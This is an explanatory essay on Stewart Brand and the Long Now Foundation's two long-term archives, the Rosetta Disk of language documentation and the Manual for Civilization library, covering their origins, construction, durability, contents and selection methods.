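# Stewart Brand, the Rosetta Project and the Manual for Civilization

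## Why Stewart Brand and Long Now wanted a 10,000-year library

Stewart Brand is an American writer and organizer who co-founded the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco non-profit that promotes thinking on a 10,000-year scale. Long Now has made two archives meant to carry knowledge far into the future. The Rosetta Disk, first completed in 2008, is a three-inch metal disk with microscopic pages on more than 1,500 languages. The Manual for Civilization is a library, planned at about 3,500 volumes, of the books Long Now judged most useful for sustaining or rebuilding civilization. It fills the shelves of The Interval, Long Now's bar and café at Fort Mason in San Francisco.

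Brand made his name in 1968 with the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which *'Just Launch and Raise a Flag. People Show Up'*, from Miller's Book Review, describes as a mix of product reviews and philosophy. Its cover carried the phrase "access to tools". The idea was that ordinary people could do a great deal for themselves once they knew which tools and books existed and where to get them. Brand's website describes his later career in similar terms, as building "platforms that connect practical tools with expansive thinking". Those platforms include The WELL, an early online community, and Long Now. A shelf of books for rebuilding civilization looks a lot like a descendant of the Catalog, though Brand did not propose it.

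Long Now grew out of a 1993 proposal by Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, for a huge mechanical clock that would tick once a year. He proposed it because he thought people had stopped imagining anything beyond the year 2000. Hillis, Brand and seven others set up the foundation in 1996. According to an early statement of purpose from Long Now, the musician Brian Eno suggested the phrase "the long now", and the futurist Peter Schwartz suggested 10,000 years because agriculture began about that long ago and he wanted to look equally far ahead.

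The founders added the library to their plans after the clock, when they decided that the clock supplied long-term context but no content. They wanted "a library of the deep future, for the deep future". They first suggested it might hold scientific studies that run for many generations and a "Responsibility Record" of policy decisions with distant consequences. They planned one site in a city, where people would see it, and a later one in a desert, where it would last. The early library was meant to give a functioning civilization a longer memory, and had little to do with restarting civilization after a collapse.

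This plan became the 10,000-Year Library, a lasting archive of human knowledge, and Long Now held a conference at Stanford in 2000 on how to build one. In his speech there, *The Ten-Thousand-Year Clock and Library* (2000), the novelist Bruce Sterling warned of the problems the project would probably face within a decade or so. Long Now also recruited Stanford's chief librarian, Michael Keller, according to *Now and Forever*.

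### The digital dark age

Computers made the library urgent because they raised the prospect of a digital dark age, a period that later historians cannot study because its digital records have become unreadable. Brand didn't coin the phrase, but his *Escaping the Digital Dark Age* (1999) is one of the best-known statements of the worry, and its argument has four steps.

Storage media decay. Brand gives magnetic tape and CD-ROMs about ten years. Even if a disk survives, the equipment needed to read it disappears. Somebody who kept a 5¼-inch floppy in perfect condition still needs a working drive, the program that wrote the file, the operating system it ran on and a machine to run it all. If any one of these is missing, the file can't be read.

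Third, Brand distinguishes storage from preservation. Storage had become so cheap that, by one estimate he cites, the world had more room for data than data to put in it. Preservation means keeping information cataloged, accessible and usable on current equipment, and that work never ends. Brand quotes a former Berkeley librarian who said that his profession recopied digital documents every 18 months, or sooner if the technology changed, whereas a book on acid-free paper would last 500 years in decent air-conditioning. Finally, new information pays for itself, but Brand sees "no business case for archives", so preservation falls to libraries, universities and government agencies, which may lack the money or the mandate.

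Much of this thinking took shape at Time and Bits, a meeting that two Getty institutes and Long Now held at the Getty Center in Los Angeles on February 8–10, 1998 (Long Now, *TIME & BITS*, 1998). Margaret MacLean, one of the organizers, called it Brand's "brainchild" in an interview archived by Long Now. Brand reports that Hillis told the meeting that people used to value copies and look after them because copying was hard, but now treat them as worthless because they are so common. Hillis added that earlier civilizations wrote important things on clay and stone, which lasted thousands of years, and later ones on parchment, which lasted hundreds. Because our own records are on media that won't outlast us, he expected historians to find a blank in the record for the late twentieth century.

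### Does data have a half-life of five years?

Brand also claimed that the "half-life of data is currently about five years", but he gave no source and did not say what counted as data. The figure may well have come from a quip by RAND Corporation researcher Jeff Rothenberg that digital information lasts forever or five years, "whichever comes first". Brand had quoted it three months earlier in a magazine essay, which Long Now has republished. Rothenberg called his own line "only slightly facetious".

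Taken literally, a five-year half-life means that a quarter of the data remains after ten years and about 3% after twenty-five. The best evidence for checking this covers only web pages. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of pages that existed in 2013 were gone by October 2023. At Brand's rate, 75% would have been gone. If pages vanish at a steady rate, Pew's figure implies a half-life of more than fourteen years.

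Other samples look worse. Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, followed 27.3 million web addresses first archived between 1996 and 2021 and found about 65% of them dead in 2023. They calculated a half-life of around two years: nine for the front pages of sites, and only one for pages deeper inside. That seems to make Brand an optimist. But they calculated it only from pages that had already died, which is a bit like working out life expectancy in a graveyard. In the same sample, nearly half of the addresses first archived between 1996 and 2000 still worked in 2023, where Brand's rate would have left a few percent. (The early years of the sample lean heavily toward front pages, which last longer, and a working address may now show something quite different.)

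Many documents behind dead links also survive as archived copies, and this matters more than the exact rate at which links die. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked up Pew's 5.4 million addresses in the Wayback Machine, the Archive's public collection of old web pages. About a quarter of the addresses were dead, but only one in ten were dead with no saved copy. For the 2013 pages, counting saved copies reduces the loss from 38% to roughly 23%. These figures somewhat overstate the Archive's coverage, because the Wayback Machine takes in material from the same web crawl that supplied much of Pew's sample. Another 18% of the addresses still worked but had no saved copy.

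So five years is a fair guess for some kinds of web page and a poor one for data in general.

### What copying and emulation solved

David Rosenthal, an engineer who works on digital preservation, gave the most direct reply to the dark age argument in a talk he published as *Are We Facing a "Digital Dark Age?"* (2011). He went back to the 1995 article in which Rothenberg had raised the alarm and found that no file format in wide use then had since become unreadable. Drives that read CDs were still common. The web had also changed the incentives, because once millions of people read a format with software that its publisher doesn't control, breaking that format mostly hurts whoever breaks it. When Microsoft announced in 2008 that Office would drop some very old formats, customers rebelled and the company backed down within a week.

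Emulation had worked out even better. An emulator is a program that imitates an old computer on a new one, so that the original software can run and open the original file. Rothenberg had favored this approach, and a summary of his report for CLIR, an American library council, describes the aim as running obsolete systems on "future, unknown systems". He assumed that archivists would have to write the emulators, but the computer industry wrote them for its own reasons. Brand had seen some of this coming. In the 1999 essay he praised the hobbyists who kept reviving *Pac-Man* and *Frogger* on new machines as a hopeful sign.

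Rosenthal mostly agrees with the second half of Brand's argument, about labor and money. The real obstacles he lists are first the quantity of material and the cost of keeping it, followed by copyright law. In 2011 he put the price of preservation at between 50 cents and more than $10 per gigabyte per year, depending on who did it. The Internet Archive replaced 2,453 disk drives in 2015. The institutions Brand hoped would do the work can also fail. Universities and similar bodies keep research in online collections called repositories, and *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) identifies 824 dead ones. The Wayback Machine had snapshots of 680 of them, though a snapshot may not include every paper in the repository.

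Most of this material survived because many copies of it were spread around, a principle archivists call LOCKSS, for "lots of copies keep stuff safe." Rosenthal's history of printing suggests how this principle can hold even if, as Hillis complained, plentiful copies make people careless. Rosenthal points out that a pile of books in Gutenberg's shop was hardly safer than one manuscript in a monastery. Books became safe when booksellers and libraries scattered them, because one fire or careless owner could no longer destroy them all. Long Now adopted the same principle for the Rosetta Disk.

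Digital copies and emulators work only while somebody keeps computers running, which limits their use for a 10,000-year library. Rosenthal's evidence covers about fifteen years, all of them with a working computer industry, so we can't infer much from it about a century in which that industry shrank or disappeared.

### Fast parts and slow parts

Brand's book *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999) makes the positive case that a civilization needs slow memory. His theory, which he calls pace layers, divides a civilization into six layers, from fastest to slowest: fashion and art, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture, and nature. Long Now's *Pace Layering* reprints the chapter that explains it. When a shock comes, the fast layers react and experiment while the slow ones carry on as before. New ideas that survive the experiments pass down to the slower layers, which in turn constrain the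 faster ones. As Brand puts it, "Fast learns, slow remembers." He models this on a conifer forest, where a needle changes within a year, the forest over a thousand years, and the wider biome over ten thousand.

Brand says problems start when one layer forces its speed on another, as when commerce uses up forests and fisheries at a commercial pace. He makes nearly the same complaint about digital records in the 1999 essay, where he says the technology industry plans only as far as next year's upgrade, while "civilizational time is measured in centuries". In terms of the layers, culture now depends on commerce to preserve its records.

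Dubberly Design Office's *Pace Layers Models* (2022) shows that Brand developed his pace layers diagram from an earlier scheme about buildings, which he had based on the architect Frank Duffy's "shearing layers". At a 2015 talk he cheerfully called the diagram "a data free document", according to The Interval's *Pace Layers Thinking*. It is a way of looking at things, not evidence that a slow archive makes a civilization more likely to survive.

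Brand himself applied the fast-and-slow idea to archives, though without the six layers or the name. In the 1998 magazine essay, he proposed two paths for any digital work worth keeping. Users would keep moving it to new formats and machines, and every so often somebody would etch the current version onto a permanent disk. If users ever stopped passing the work along, someone could start again from the last disk. Calling the Rosetta Disk the slow path and the Manual the fast one goes beyond what he wrote there. The comparison fits only loosely, because Brand's two paths carry the same work, whereas the disk and the Manual hold different things and neither could be used to restore the other.

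### Neglect and upkeep

The two archives depend on opposite assumptions about their future owners. The disk is meant for owners who may do nothing to maintain it. Its pages are tiny pictures of text, so a reader needs magnification but no software, and the Rosetta Project, Long Now's effort to document the world's languages, stresses that it has "no platform or format dependency". Paper has some of the same advantage. Rosenthal says it survives "benign neglect" and that a box of it in a basement is good for a hundred years.

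The Manual is made of paper too, but Long Now meant to preserve it through use. Before The Interval opened, Long Now promised "a living collection", with events where people could argue for adding or removing books. This is closer to Brand's own view of preservation. "Exercise is always the best preserver," he wrote in 1998, giving the example of scripture, which lasts because every age copies and studies it. He also passed on the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's suggestion that artificial intelligences might exercise digital works, since these would soon outnumber their possible human users.

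Maintenance has since become Brand's main subject. In *Maintenance of Everything, part one* (2026), he defines it as "the whole grand process of keeping a thing going". The publisher's description presents a central paradox, that maintenance is absolutely necessary but also optional, because anyone can put it off until the thing breaks. *Escaping the Digital Dark Age* describes the same problem in digital preservation, and the new book extends it to boats and rifles. Brand doesn't claim to have solved it, and in an introduction quoted in *Maintenance in this larger sense has nothing optional about it* (2026), he doubts that there are any interesting "laws" of maintenance to find.

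The book also covers the history of manuals. In *New section of my MAINTENANCE book is online* (2023), Brand told a mailing list that three of the six great manuals he discusses "were created explicitly to break through class barriers". They are Diderot's *Encyclopedia*, Nicholas Culpeper's guide for midwives and Joseph Moxon's handbook of trades. Brand is returning to the idea behind the *Whole Earth Catalog*, that a manual gives a skill to people who have been shut out of it. Those people are usually alive now. His website's summary of a 2024 essay says that our real work is managing civilization's continuity, "rather than fixating on how civilization might end". A library for restarting everything from scratch is slightly at odds with that view.

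### Who did what

Brand deserves only part of the credit he often gets for both archives. Kevin Kelly, a Long Now board member and the founding executive editor of *Wired*, told the story of the disk for Long Now in 2008. At the Getty meeting, Brewster Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive, suggested a new technique for etching pages onto metal. Long Now then looked for something worth etching. The idea of a modern Rosetta Stone came up during a group trip to an archaeological site, though Kelly doesn't say who had it. Doug Carlston, a software entrepreneur on the board, proposed the Book of Genesis as the parallel text, the passage that would appear in every language so that a reader of one could work out another.

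Long Now expected the Rosetta disk to take a year, but it took eight. Jim Mason, an artist and linguist, led the collecting, at first almost as an art project, and gradually won over academic linguists. Laura Welcher was directing the Rosetta Project by the time the disk was finished. The project credits Brand with designing and developing the disk, alongside Mason, Welcher, Kevin Kelly, Kurt Bollacker, Paul Donald and Alexander Rose, Long Now's executive director.

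Brand had an even smaller part in the Manual. Long Now traces the Manual to a meeting that Kahle hosted at the Internet Archive with Kelly, Rose and the librarians Rick and Megan Prelinger, and does not list Brand among those present. He contributed a list of books from his personal libraries, as did Eno, the novelist Neal Stephenson and more than a dozen others. His main contributions to the two projects were the argument for having them and a good part of the institution that carried them out.

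## How the Rosetta Disk is made, what it holds and where the copies are

The disk's etching technique came from Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which wanted records that could survive a nuclear attack, according to Network Computing. In 1995 the laboratory announced that it could write on steel pins with a focused ion beam, a narrow stream of charged atoms that knocks material off a surface. An inch-long pin would hold four sets of encyclopedias, according to the announcement, which Milevski (1995), in *HD-ROM*, forwarded to a mailing list for conservators. Norsam Technologies licensed the method and promised Long Now 350,000 pages on a three-inch nickel disk.

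Long Now's plan to finish in a year depended on two false assumptions. Norsam's process could not yet handle a collection as large as Long Now wanted, and nobody had gathered the translations. Kelly (2000) wrote in *The Rosetta Disk* that a few institutions held most of the world's versions of the opening of Genesis. Eight years later Long Now admitted that neither such a library nor a central store of information about languages had existed.

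The Rosetta Project had to build its own collection of language documents. Staff and graduate students, dozens of them at busy times, scanned grammars, dictionaries and collections of texts from local university libraries. SIL International, a Christian organization that studies minority languages, contributed scans of most of the printed documents in its archives. According to the Rosetta Project's *Rosetta Collection*, the National Science Foundation gave the project $1 million in 2004, and during the grant the collection more than doubled, to over 70,000 pages on more than 2,500 languages.

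The disk holds only a selection of this. The design in 2000 allowed 27 pages for each of 1,000 languages. The finished disk has about 13,000 pages on more than 1,500 languages, or roughly nine each, so it covers more languages in much less detail.

### From a scanned page to nickel

An ion beam cuts a tiny picture of each page into a silicon disk, which serves as a mold. According to Enterprise Storage Forum's *Storage That Really Lasts* (2008), this costs around 20 cents a page, and pictures take longer than text. Norsam then deposits nickel on the silicon to make a cast, with letters that stand about 100 nanometers, or a ten-thousandth of a millimeter, above the surface. One master can produce several identical disks.

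To the naked eye this side looks like a mirror with a faint rainbow on it, so someone who picks it up has no particular reason to put it under a microscope. The other side is meant to give them a reason. It is a separate piece of titanium with a black coating, and Norsam burned text through the coating with a laser so that the pale metal shows. The beam was only 10 microns (0.01 millimeters) wide, so it had to fill in the large letters by crosshatching. Each face took more than 36 hours, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Macro to Micro Etching*.

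The text is a single message in eight major languages. Each version starts with letters about a centimeter high and spirals inward toward a picture of the Earth, shrinking until it is too small to read with the naked eye. The English version ends, "Magnify 1,000 times to find over 13,000 pages of language documentation." Even people who can't read any of the eight languages may wonder why the writing keeps getting smaller.

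The disk sits inside a four-inch sphere. The top half is a glass dome that magnifies six times, enough to follow the spiral further but not to read a page. The bottom half is steel, with a hollow that holds a stylus and a steel ribbon on which each owner can scratch a name, place and date.

For a later disk, 2 centimeters across and designed to be worn around the neck, the project worked with a company called NanoRosetta and no longer used silicon or an ion beam. A laser draws the pages on a light-sensitive coating on a glass plate. Technicians develop the plate like photographic film and then grow a thin disk of solid nickel on it. The Rosetta Project's *Rosetta Wearable Disk* describes this process as reliable, faster and cheaper, and the wearable as the first version that might spread widely.

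### How small can a page get?

A letter-size page is 216 mm wide, but on the 2008 disk it is about 0.4 mm wide, according to the Rosetta Project. A microscope must therefore magnify the page about 540 times to show it at full size.

Norsam's original promise would have meant much smaller pages. One face of a three-inch disk has an area of about 4,560 square millimeters. Fitting 350,000 pages on it would leave each page 0.013 square millimeters, a square about 0.11 mm on a side, which requires a reduction of roughly 1,900 times. Ordinary light microscopes can't separate details much closer together than 0.2 microns, however strong the lens. A lowercase letter in a printed book is a little under 2 mm high. It is still about fifteen times the size of the smallest detail that light can show when shrunk 540 times, but only four or five times that size when shrunk 1,900 times, and its strokes start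 to run together.

The Rosetta Project's *Technology* puts the capacity of a slightly smaller disk at 200,000 pages, or about 30,000 if they must be readable with an optical microscope at 1,000 times magnification. Reading the smaller pages would take an electron microscope, which is a lot to expect of whoever finds the disk, so the project chose legibility. The finished disk holds less than half the lower number of pages.

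The published numbers for the disk don't quite agree. Long Now has given the page count as 13,000, 13,500 and, in the Rosetta Project's *About*, nearly 14,000. Published page widths are 0.4 and 0.5 mm, and the recommended magnification ranges from 500 to 1,000. The different magnifications are partly compatible, since a reader can make out the text at 500 and read it more comfortably at 750.

The wearable's inscription specifies a magnification of only 100. The difference presumably comes from the type. The 2008 pages are scans of whatever books the project could find, while the wearable's text was digital from the start, so its designers could choose the font and size. The wearable's pages aren't much larger, since even if 1,000 of them filled the whole 2-centimeter face, each would be just over half a millimeter wide.

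### What a decipherer could do with it

For each language, the project tried to include a description of the speakers, a map, the writing system, the sounds, the grammar, a list of basic words and some texts. The Rosetta Project's *Concept* says that many of the texts are transcribed oral stories, contrary to some reports that the disk holds only Genesis in 1,500 languages. Index codes use a typeface that machines can read easily, in case a future reader has a microscope that can use them.

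The word list is called a Swadesh list, after the linguist Morris Swadesh, who developed it in the mid-twentieth century and settled on 100 basic concepts, such as "water" and "two". He wanted to measure how fast languages replace their words. Linguists dropped that project for decades, though some have since revived it with computers. Because linguists have collected the same list for a great many languages, readers of the disk can compare words for the same concepts across languages.

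Suppose that in the distant future, somebody who still understands some form of Spanish finds a shelf of books in Swahili, which nobody can read anymore. She looks up Genesis in both languages on the disk. Names such as Adam and Eden should sound similar in both, so she can work out the sounds of some letters. The first chapter counts the days and repeats whole phrases, which gives her numbers and a few common words. The Swadesh list adds about a hundred more words. If the disk's Swahili grammar is written in a language she knows, she can get much further and then start on the books.

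The project's director, Laura Welcher, has since written about the disk's limits as Laura Buszard-Welcher. Buszard-Welcher (2022) points out that the original Rosetta Stone matters because it helped scholars read a much larger body of Egyptian writing, while the decree on it isn't very important today. By the same reasoning, an entry on the disk is most valuable for a language that has left plenty of other texts. Many of the smaller languages have left very little, so the disk holds a short record of them but can't help anyone read much else.

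Buszard-Welcher's best example of how little a record can convey is Yahi, a language of California. Its last speaker, Ishi, told stories to the linguist Edward Sapir in 1915. Decades later, she and a group of other linguists had Sapir's expert transcriptions, his running English translations, and a dictionary and grammar of closely related languages. With no speakers left to ask, they still couldn't be certain what some passages meant, including one in which a grizzly bear seems to drift up on the smoke of a fire and through a hole in the sky. They shared a language with Sapir, lived within a century of him, and had far more than nine pages to work from.

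### How long will the nickel last?

The usual lifespan estimate of 2,000 to 10,000 years came from the people selling the disks. In 2000, Kelly attributed it to the makers, and Physics Today's *Storing data for centuries* (2008) credits the upper figure to Norsam's president, John Bishop. Roger Stutz, one of the inventors at Los Alamos, had been more cautious. Wolfe (1995), in *HD-ROM*, reports that Stutz estimated a steel pin would last 1,000 years with minimal care and 5,000 with very vigilant care. By minimal care he meant monitoring the humidity, temperature and acidity around it.

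Los Alamos tested one of Norsam's disks, and LISNews, a site for librarians, reproduced the abstract. The text stayed readable after up to 65 hours in air at up to 300 °C. It also survived 15 weeks in salt water, tap water and simulated sea air. A serious building fire gets much hotter than 300 °C, though, and the testers warned that their corrosion results "cannot be extrapolated to very long times". The disk they tested was also a thin layer of nickel on silicon, whereas the Rosetta Project describes its own as solid nickel.

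The abstract on LISNews gives the corrosion rate in salt water as about 1 mm a year. That can't be right, because the disk would have lost more than a quarter of a millimeter in 15 weeks, and the text with it. The original figure was probably one micron. But even at that rate, a disk would lose a millimeter in a thousand years, and the letters on the Rosetta Disk are a tenth of a micron high, so I wouldn't count on the text surviving at the bottom of the sea.

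Scratches may be a bigger danger than salt. Lamartin, Stutz and Alexander wrote in *Long, long-term storage* (1998) that the medium needed protection against abrasion and some chemicals. The sphere protects the 2008 disks from knocks and scratches but lets air in. A pendant gets more wear. In 2016, Welcher was working at the Molecular Foundry, a research center at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, on a way to protect the lettering (Molecular Foundry, *The Atlantic Features Work of Foundry User Long Now Foundation*, 2016). The project has mentioned a very thin protective coating as one possibility.

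Nickel that stays dry and unscratched may well last for thousands of years, though no test has shown this.

### Where the copies are

By 2000 Long Now had a single prototype. The European Space Agency was building a comet probe called Rosetta, noticed the shared name and offered Long Now a place on board. The agency launched the probe in March 2004 with the next disk, which was pure nickel and held about 6,000 pages (some accounts give 6,500). The probe reached comet 67P/Churyumov–Gerasimenko in 2014, and the agency ended the mission in September 2016 with a hard landing on the comet's surface. The disk is presumably still on the comet, which orbits the Sun every six and a half years, but its condition since the landing is unknown.

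Long Now finished the first full edition in 2008 and offered the disks to donors who gave at least $25,000. It reported five disks that year but six in a note added in 2023, without explaining the difference. One went to the Oliver Wilke Foundation, a linguistic center in Frankfurt. Another owner's estate gave a disk to the University of Colorado in Boulder, according to Motherboard's *The DVD-Sized Rosetta Disk Will Preserve Human Language For Eternity*. Long Now later produced a numbered, single-sided edition for its lifetime members.

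The wearable followed in early 2017, and the first 100 sold out within the year. In December 2023 the project offered a limited supply of new pendants to people who gave $1,000 or more. In 2000 Kelly had hoped for tens of thousands of disks scattered around the world, and at these prices the project is still far from that. The wearables also hold a smaller, different archive, so they aren't additional copies of the 2008 pages.

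### Genesis and community control

In a blog post, *The Rosetta Disk*, Keulemans (2008) called Genesis a strange choice because it is ethnocentric. A translated Genesis is also usually weaker evidence of a language than a story that a speaker chose to tell. Translators of scripture tend to stay close to the source, so the translation may not show how people normally speak, and it is full of ideas from elsewhere.

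The project defended its use of Genesis mainly on the practical ground that hardly any other text exists in so many languages. Buszard-Welcher thinks Bible translations are probably the largest collection of parallel texts in the world. The 2000 design also paired Genesis with local creation stories. A stiff, literal translation of Genesis is poor evidence of natural speech, but it helps a decipherer, who needs to match it phrase by phrase with another version.

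The wearable replaced Genesis with the preamble to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The project gave lack of space as the reason, though the change could also be read as an answer to the critics. The wearable covers more than 1,000 languages, but the project put the number with a version of the Declaration at over 300, so many of the wearable's languages have no parallel text, only a Swadesh list.

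The harder objection is about who decides what goes into an archive. Outsiders wrote much of the documentation of small languages, and many Indigenous scholars argue that communities should have authority over records of their own languages, including the right to restrict them. *The Open Handbook of Linguistic Data Management* (Berez-Kroeker, McDonnell and colleagues, 2022), where Buszard-Welcher's essay first appeared, has a chapter on Indigenous people and the ethics of linguistic data.

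Buszard-Welcher gives an example from her work on Potawatomi, a Great Lakes language. In the 1920s the researcher Huron Smith recorded the tribe's plants in detail but listed many of their uses only as "medicine". She and a Potawatomi elder guessed that whoever taught Smith had held back the rest because strangers might misuse it and hurt someone. The Rosetta Project, by contrast, makes everything in its digital archive public. A page can be removed from a website if a community asks, but not from a nickel disk on a comet.

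The project revised its consent forms for people depositing new material, but this does little about the old books it scanned from libraries. Buszard-Welcher proposes that archives work much more closely with the communities concerned and help them set up their own archives if they want to. She also gives the best argument for keeping the old records, which is that Potawatomi speakers can revive verb forms that have dropped out of use only because priests and linguists once wrote them down.

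### The online archive and PanLex

Most of what the project collected never went onto a disk. The Internet Archive now houses the online collection, which includes recordings and over 100,000 pages on more than 2,500 languages. The Rosetta Project's *Interactive Disk* lets anyone zoom in on the 2008 pages without a microscope. It also mentions a backup of the archive at Stanford. The *Rosetta Project* entry in the directory of DELAMAN, a network of language archives, describes the collection as still expanding. This is weak evidence of recent growth, because the wording closely follows the project's own and the project already claimed more than 2,500 languages in the 2000s.

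PanLex, the source of the wearable's word lists, joined Long Now in 2012. The Rosetta Project's *PanLex joins Rosetta at Long Now* explains that the database links words with the same meaning across languages, while other tools translate whole sentences. After ten years of work, it had drawn on 2,500 dictionaries to cover 5,700 languages, with 25 million words and 1.3 billion translations, according to the Long Now Foundation. That is nearly four times as many languages as the 2008 disk, though with much less about each. In 2026 PanLex was still online as a Long Now project. Anyone may reuse its data non-commercially, but commercial use requires written permission.

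## How the Manual for Civilization chooses and keeps its books

Alexander Rose and Kevin Kelly both attended the Internet Archive meeting where the Manual began. They also wrote about the idea separately, and had rather different libraries in mind. People often emailed Rose to propose some record that would help restart civilization. In *Manual for Civilization*, a 2010 Long Now Foundation blog post, he began a running list of material for such a record. The varied list included the *Encyclopedia Britannica*, the Foxfire books on homespun technology and a leaflet on field dressing a deer.

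Kelly wanted a much stricter library. In *The Library of Utility*, a post on his blog The Technium, he imagined about 10,000 paper books on top of a remote mountain, with instructions for recreating the infrastructure and technology of civilization. He ruled out literature, history, philosophy and speculation about the future. The building would stay sealed for much of the year and could survive for centuries untended.

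Kelly's library would also arrange its books in sequences. A reader who could already make waterproof glue would go straight to the instructions for plywood, while one who couldn't would start earlier in the sequence. Kelly doubted that an ordinary university library could do this job, because instructions for turning ore into sheet metal, for example, are usually missing from its books or scattered across many of them. Somebody would therefore have to write or compile a good part of the Library of Utility, whereas the Manual consists of books that already exist.

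### Why the Manual includes Plato and science fiction

Long Now quoted Kelly's proposal in its early plans but then built a much broader collection. The Manual has four categories. Mechanics of Civilization, which has how-to books on subjects such as navigation, midwifery and forging tools, resembles his proposal. Kelly's rules would exclude nearly everything in the other three: Cultural Canon (great works of literature, philosophy and religion), Rigorous Science Fiction (stories that describe a possible future in useful detail) and Long-term Thinking (futurism and relevant history).

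Long Now said it spread the collection this way to avoid ending up with "a bunch of books on how to make fire". Heath Rezabek, a librarian who worked on the Manual as an intern, said in 2014 that he thought the canon and the mechanics were generally useful, but that science fiction and long-term thinking were there partly because they interested Long Now's own community. A reader of his account objected that science fiction "won't show a city slicker how to grow tomatoes". Others asked why anyone would put a library for rebuilding civilization in San Francisco, where a major earthquake could destroy it. Rezabek told them to think of the collection at The Interval as a "conversation starter", and said that an archive meant for actual recovery would have to take such risks into account.

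### From nomination to shelf

Long Now first asked its board, staff, members and the donors funding The Interval which books they would want. The nomination form, the Long Now Foundation's *Manual For Civilization*, asked for a title, a category, an Amazon address and, if possible, a link to a copy at the Internet Archive. People with particular expertise could also suggest books in the comments on Long Now's blog. Anyone who donated any amount could both nominate and vote, so the people choosing books for this "crowd-curated" library were mostly Long Now's supporters.

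Long Now also invited lists from people with good libraries or special knowledge. Jill Tarter, an astronomer known for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, covered first contact, and Ami Burnham covered reproduction and birth. Long Now staff sometimes visited people's libraries. According to the Long Now Foundation, Neal Stephenson walked a visitor through his home library and picked titles off the shelves.

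Long Now sorted the nominations with All Our Ideas, an open-source voting system that Rezabek had suggested. A voter sees two books from the same category and picks one, or suggests another. The software combines these choices, so nobody has to rank a thousand titles.

This is a sensible way to find the favorites within a category. It can't settle how many of the 3,500 places should go to midwifery and how many to Plato, because voters never compare books across categories. Voters also judge each book separately. If they prefer three different blacksmithing manuals to the only book on making glass, the glass book finishes last, although it would add more to a library for rebuilding things than a third book on blacksmithing. Voting alone couldn't produce a balanced collection. Long Now's leadership blended the voters' choices with the invited lists, and Rose approved titles for inclusion.

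In February 2014, Long Now owned fewer than 15% of the titles people had suggested, and some of the others were rare. Borderlands Books and the Friends of the San Francisco Public Library helped it get the missing books, and Long Now asked supporters for books and money. At a party before The Interval opened that summer, supporters formed a human chain and passed about 1,000 volumes through the door, up the spiral staircase and to people on ladders.

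Books aren't meant to stay in the collection permanently. Besides the debates it had promised, Long Now planned to review the collection every year. Because the number of places is fixed, each new book would eventually have to replace an old one. Three years after the opening, though, Long Now said it still hoped to start an ongoing public discussion of this kind.

### How many books are there?

The most detailed count comes from an undated article by the Long Now Foundation, which The Optimist Daily (2017) summarized in June 2017. Long Now had received more than 2,500 submissions, up from about 1,400 in February 2014. Rose had approved about 1,400 of them, and 1,007 books were on the shelves, 29% of the target of 3,500. Long Now had chosen that target because it was roughly what the shelves could hold.

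The number of books had hardly changed since the bucket brigade. Some volumes from that evening may not have been approved titles, so the approved collection may have grown more than the total did. Still, the Manual seems to have acquired most of its books before it opened.

The selection wasn't very strict either. Rose had approved more than half of what people sent in. Long Now planned to gather about 5,000 titles and keep 3,500, or seven out of ten. With only 1,400 approved, it didn't yet have to cut any for lack of space.

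There is no good count of the books after 2017. 7x7's *Social Club*, a magazine article about The Interval's tenth anniversary in 2024, described the cut to about 3,500 volumes as still to come. In 2026, the Long Now Foundation's *Donate* page and The Interval's own page both mention "a library that stretches from floor to ceiling", but neither gives a number.

The digital copy is in a similar state. The Internet Archive agreed to serve as the backup and created a special collection for the Manual. By 2017 Long Now was looking for about $100,000 to scan all the books and put them online, or roughly $100 for each book then on the shelves and $29 for each of the planned 3,500.

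A personal blog post, *The Manual for Civilisation* (2019), reported that people could read 895 of the listed books on Open Library, the Archive's lending site. The following March, *the books we can use to rebuild* (2020) gave the figure as nearly 900. Many of these were probably scans the Archive already had, since the nomination form asked for links to them. Some of the books were still in copyright, so readers could only borrow them. Rose had warned in 2010 that copyright would be a problem for anyone who wanted to publish a doomsday manual before doomsday.

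About a quarter of the planned library was online by 2020. The 2024 article described the digital version as still to come, and there is no sign that Long Now has finished it since.

### A library in a bar

The shelves fill two floors. Visitors can browse the lower ones, while staff reach the upper ones by a tall ladder or from Long Now's office behind them. This is about as far from Kelly's sealed mountain library as one could get, and it was partly deliberate. Rose had been studying the world's longest-lived institutions and noticed that many of them made or served alcohol, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Celebrating The Interval’s Decennial*. (He was looking only at survivors, so this says little about the odds for any particular bar.)

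About 30,000 people visit The Interval each year. That suits an archive that Long Now means to preserve through use, although the figure doesn't show how many visitors open a book. The location also has drawbacks. When the machinist Chris Rand built new exhibits for the tenth anniversary, he had to allow for spilled drinks, broken glass, heavy foot traffic and salty air from the bay, most of which are also bad for paper.

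### What Brand chose

Brand keeps three personal libraries. In early 2014 he took the Long Now Foundation through all of them and picked 76 titles, and the foundation published the list. He didn't assign the titles to the Manual's categories, but most are easy to place. Popular science counts here as mechanics, because Long Now defines that category to include books on understanding things as well as building them.

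| Category | Titles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term thinking and history | 37 | Gibbon's *Decline and Fall*, *Collapse*, *The Art of the Long View* |
| Cultural canon | 16 | *The Iliad*, *The Prince*, Shakespeare's plays |
| Mechanics of civilization | 12 | *Conceptual Physics*, *The Elements*, the Merck home health handbook |
| Rigorous science fiction | 11 | *Dune*, the Foundation trilogy, six books by Iain M. Banks |

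A few titles could fit other categories. Daniel Kahneman's book on the psychology of judgment counts as long-term thinking because no other category suits it better, and Herodotus could be history instead of canon. Moving them would not change the overall picture much.

Brand chose fewer practical books than the 12 mechanics titles suggest, and fewer than he chose by Iain M. Banks. Eight of the 12 explain science or computing. The other four are the Merck handbook, a guide to building and maintaining trails, *A Pattern Language* (on designing towns and buildings) and Brand's own *How Buildings Learn*. There is no manual of farming, metalworking or glassmaking.

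Taken at face value, the list suggests that Brand thinks a civilization mainly needs to remember how earlier ones governed themselves, fought and declined. It includes *Thinking in Time*, on how decision-makers can use history, and *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom's study of how groups manage shared resources. These books are more useful for running a civilization than for restarting one. They also fit Brand's pace layers, since they mostly concern the slow layers of governance, culture and nature, and much less infrastructure. The list is odd given that Brand also made the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which was full of tools.

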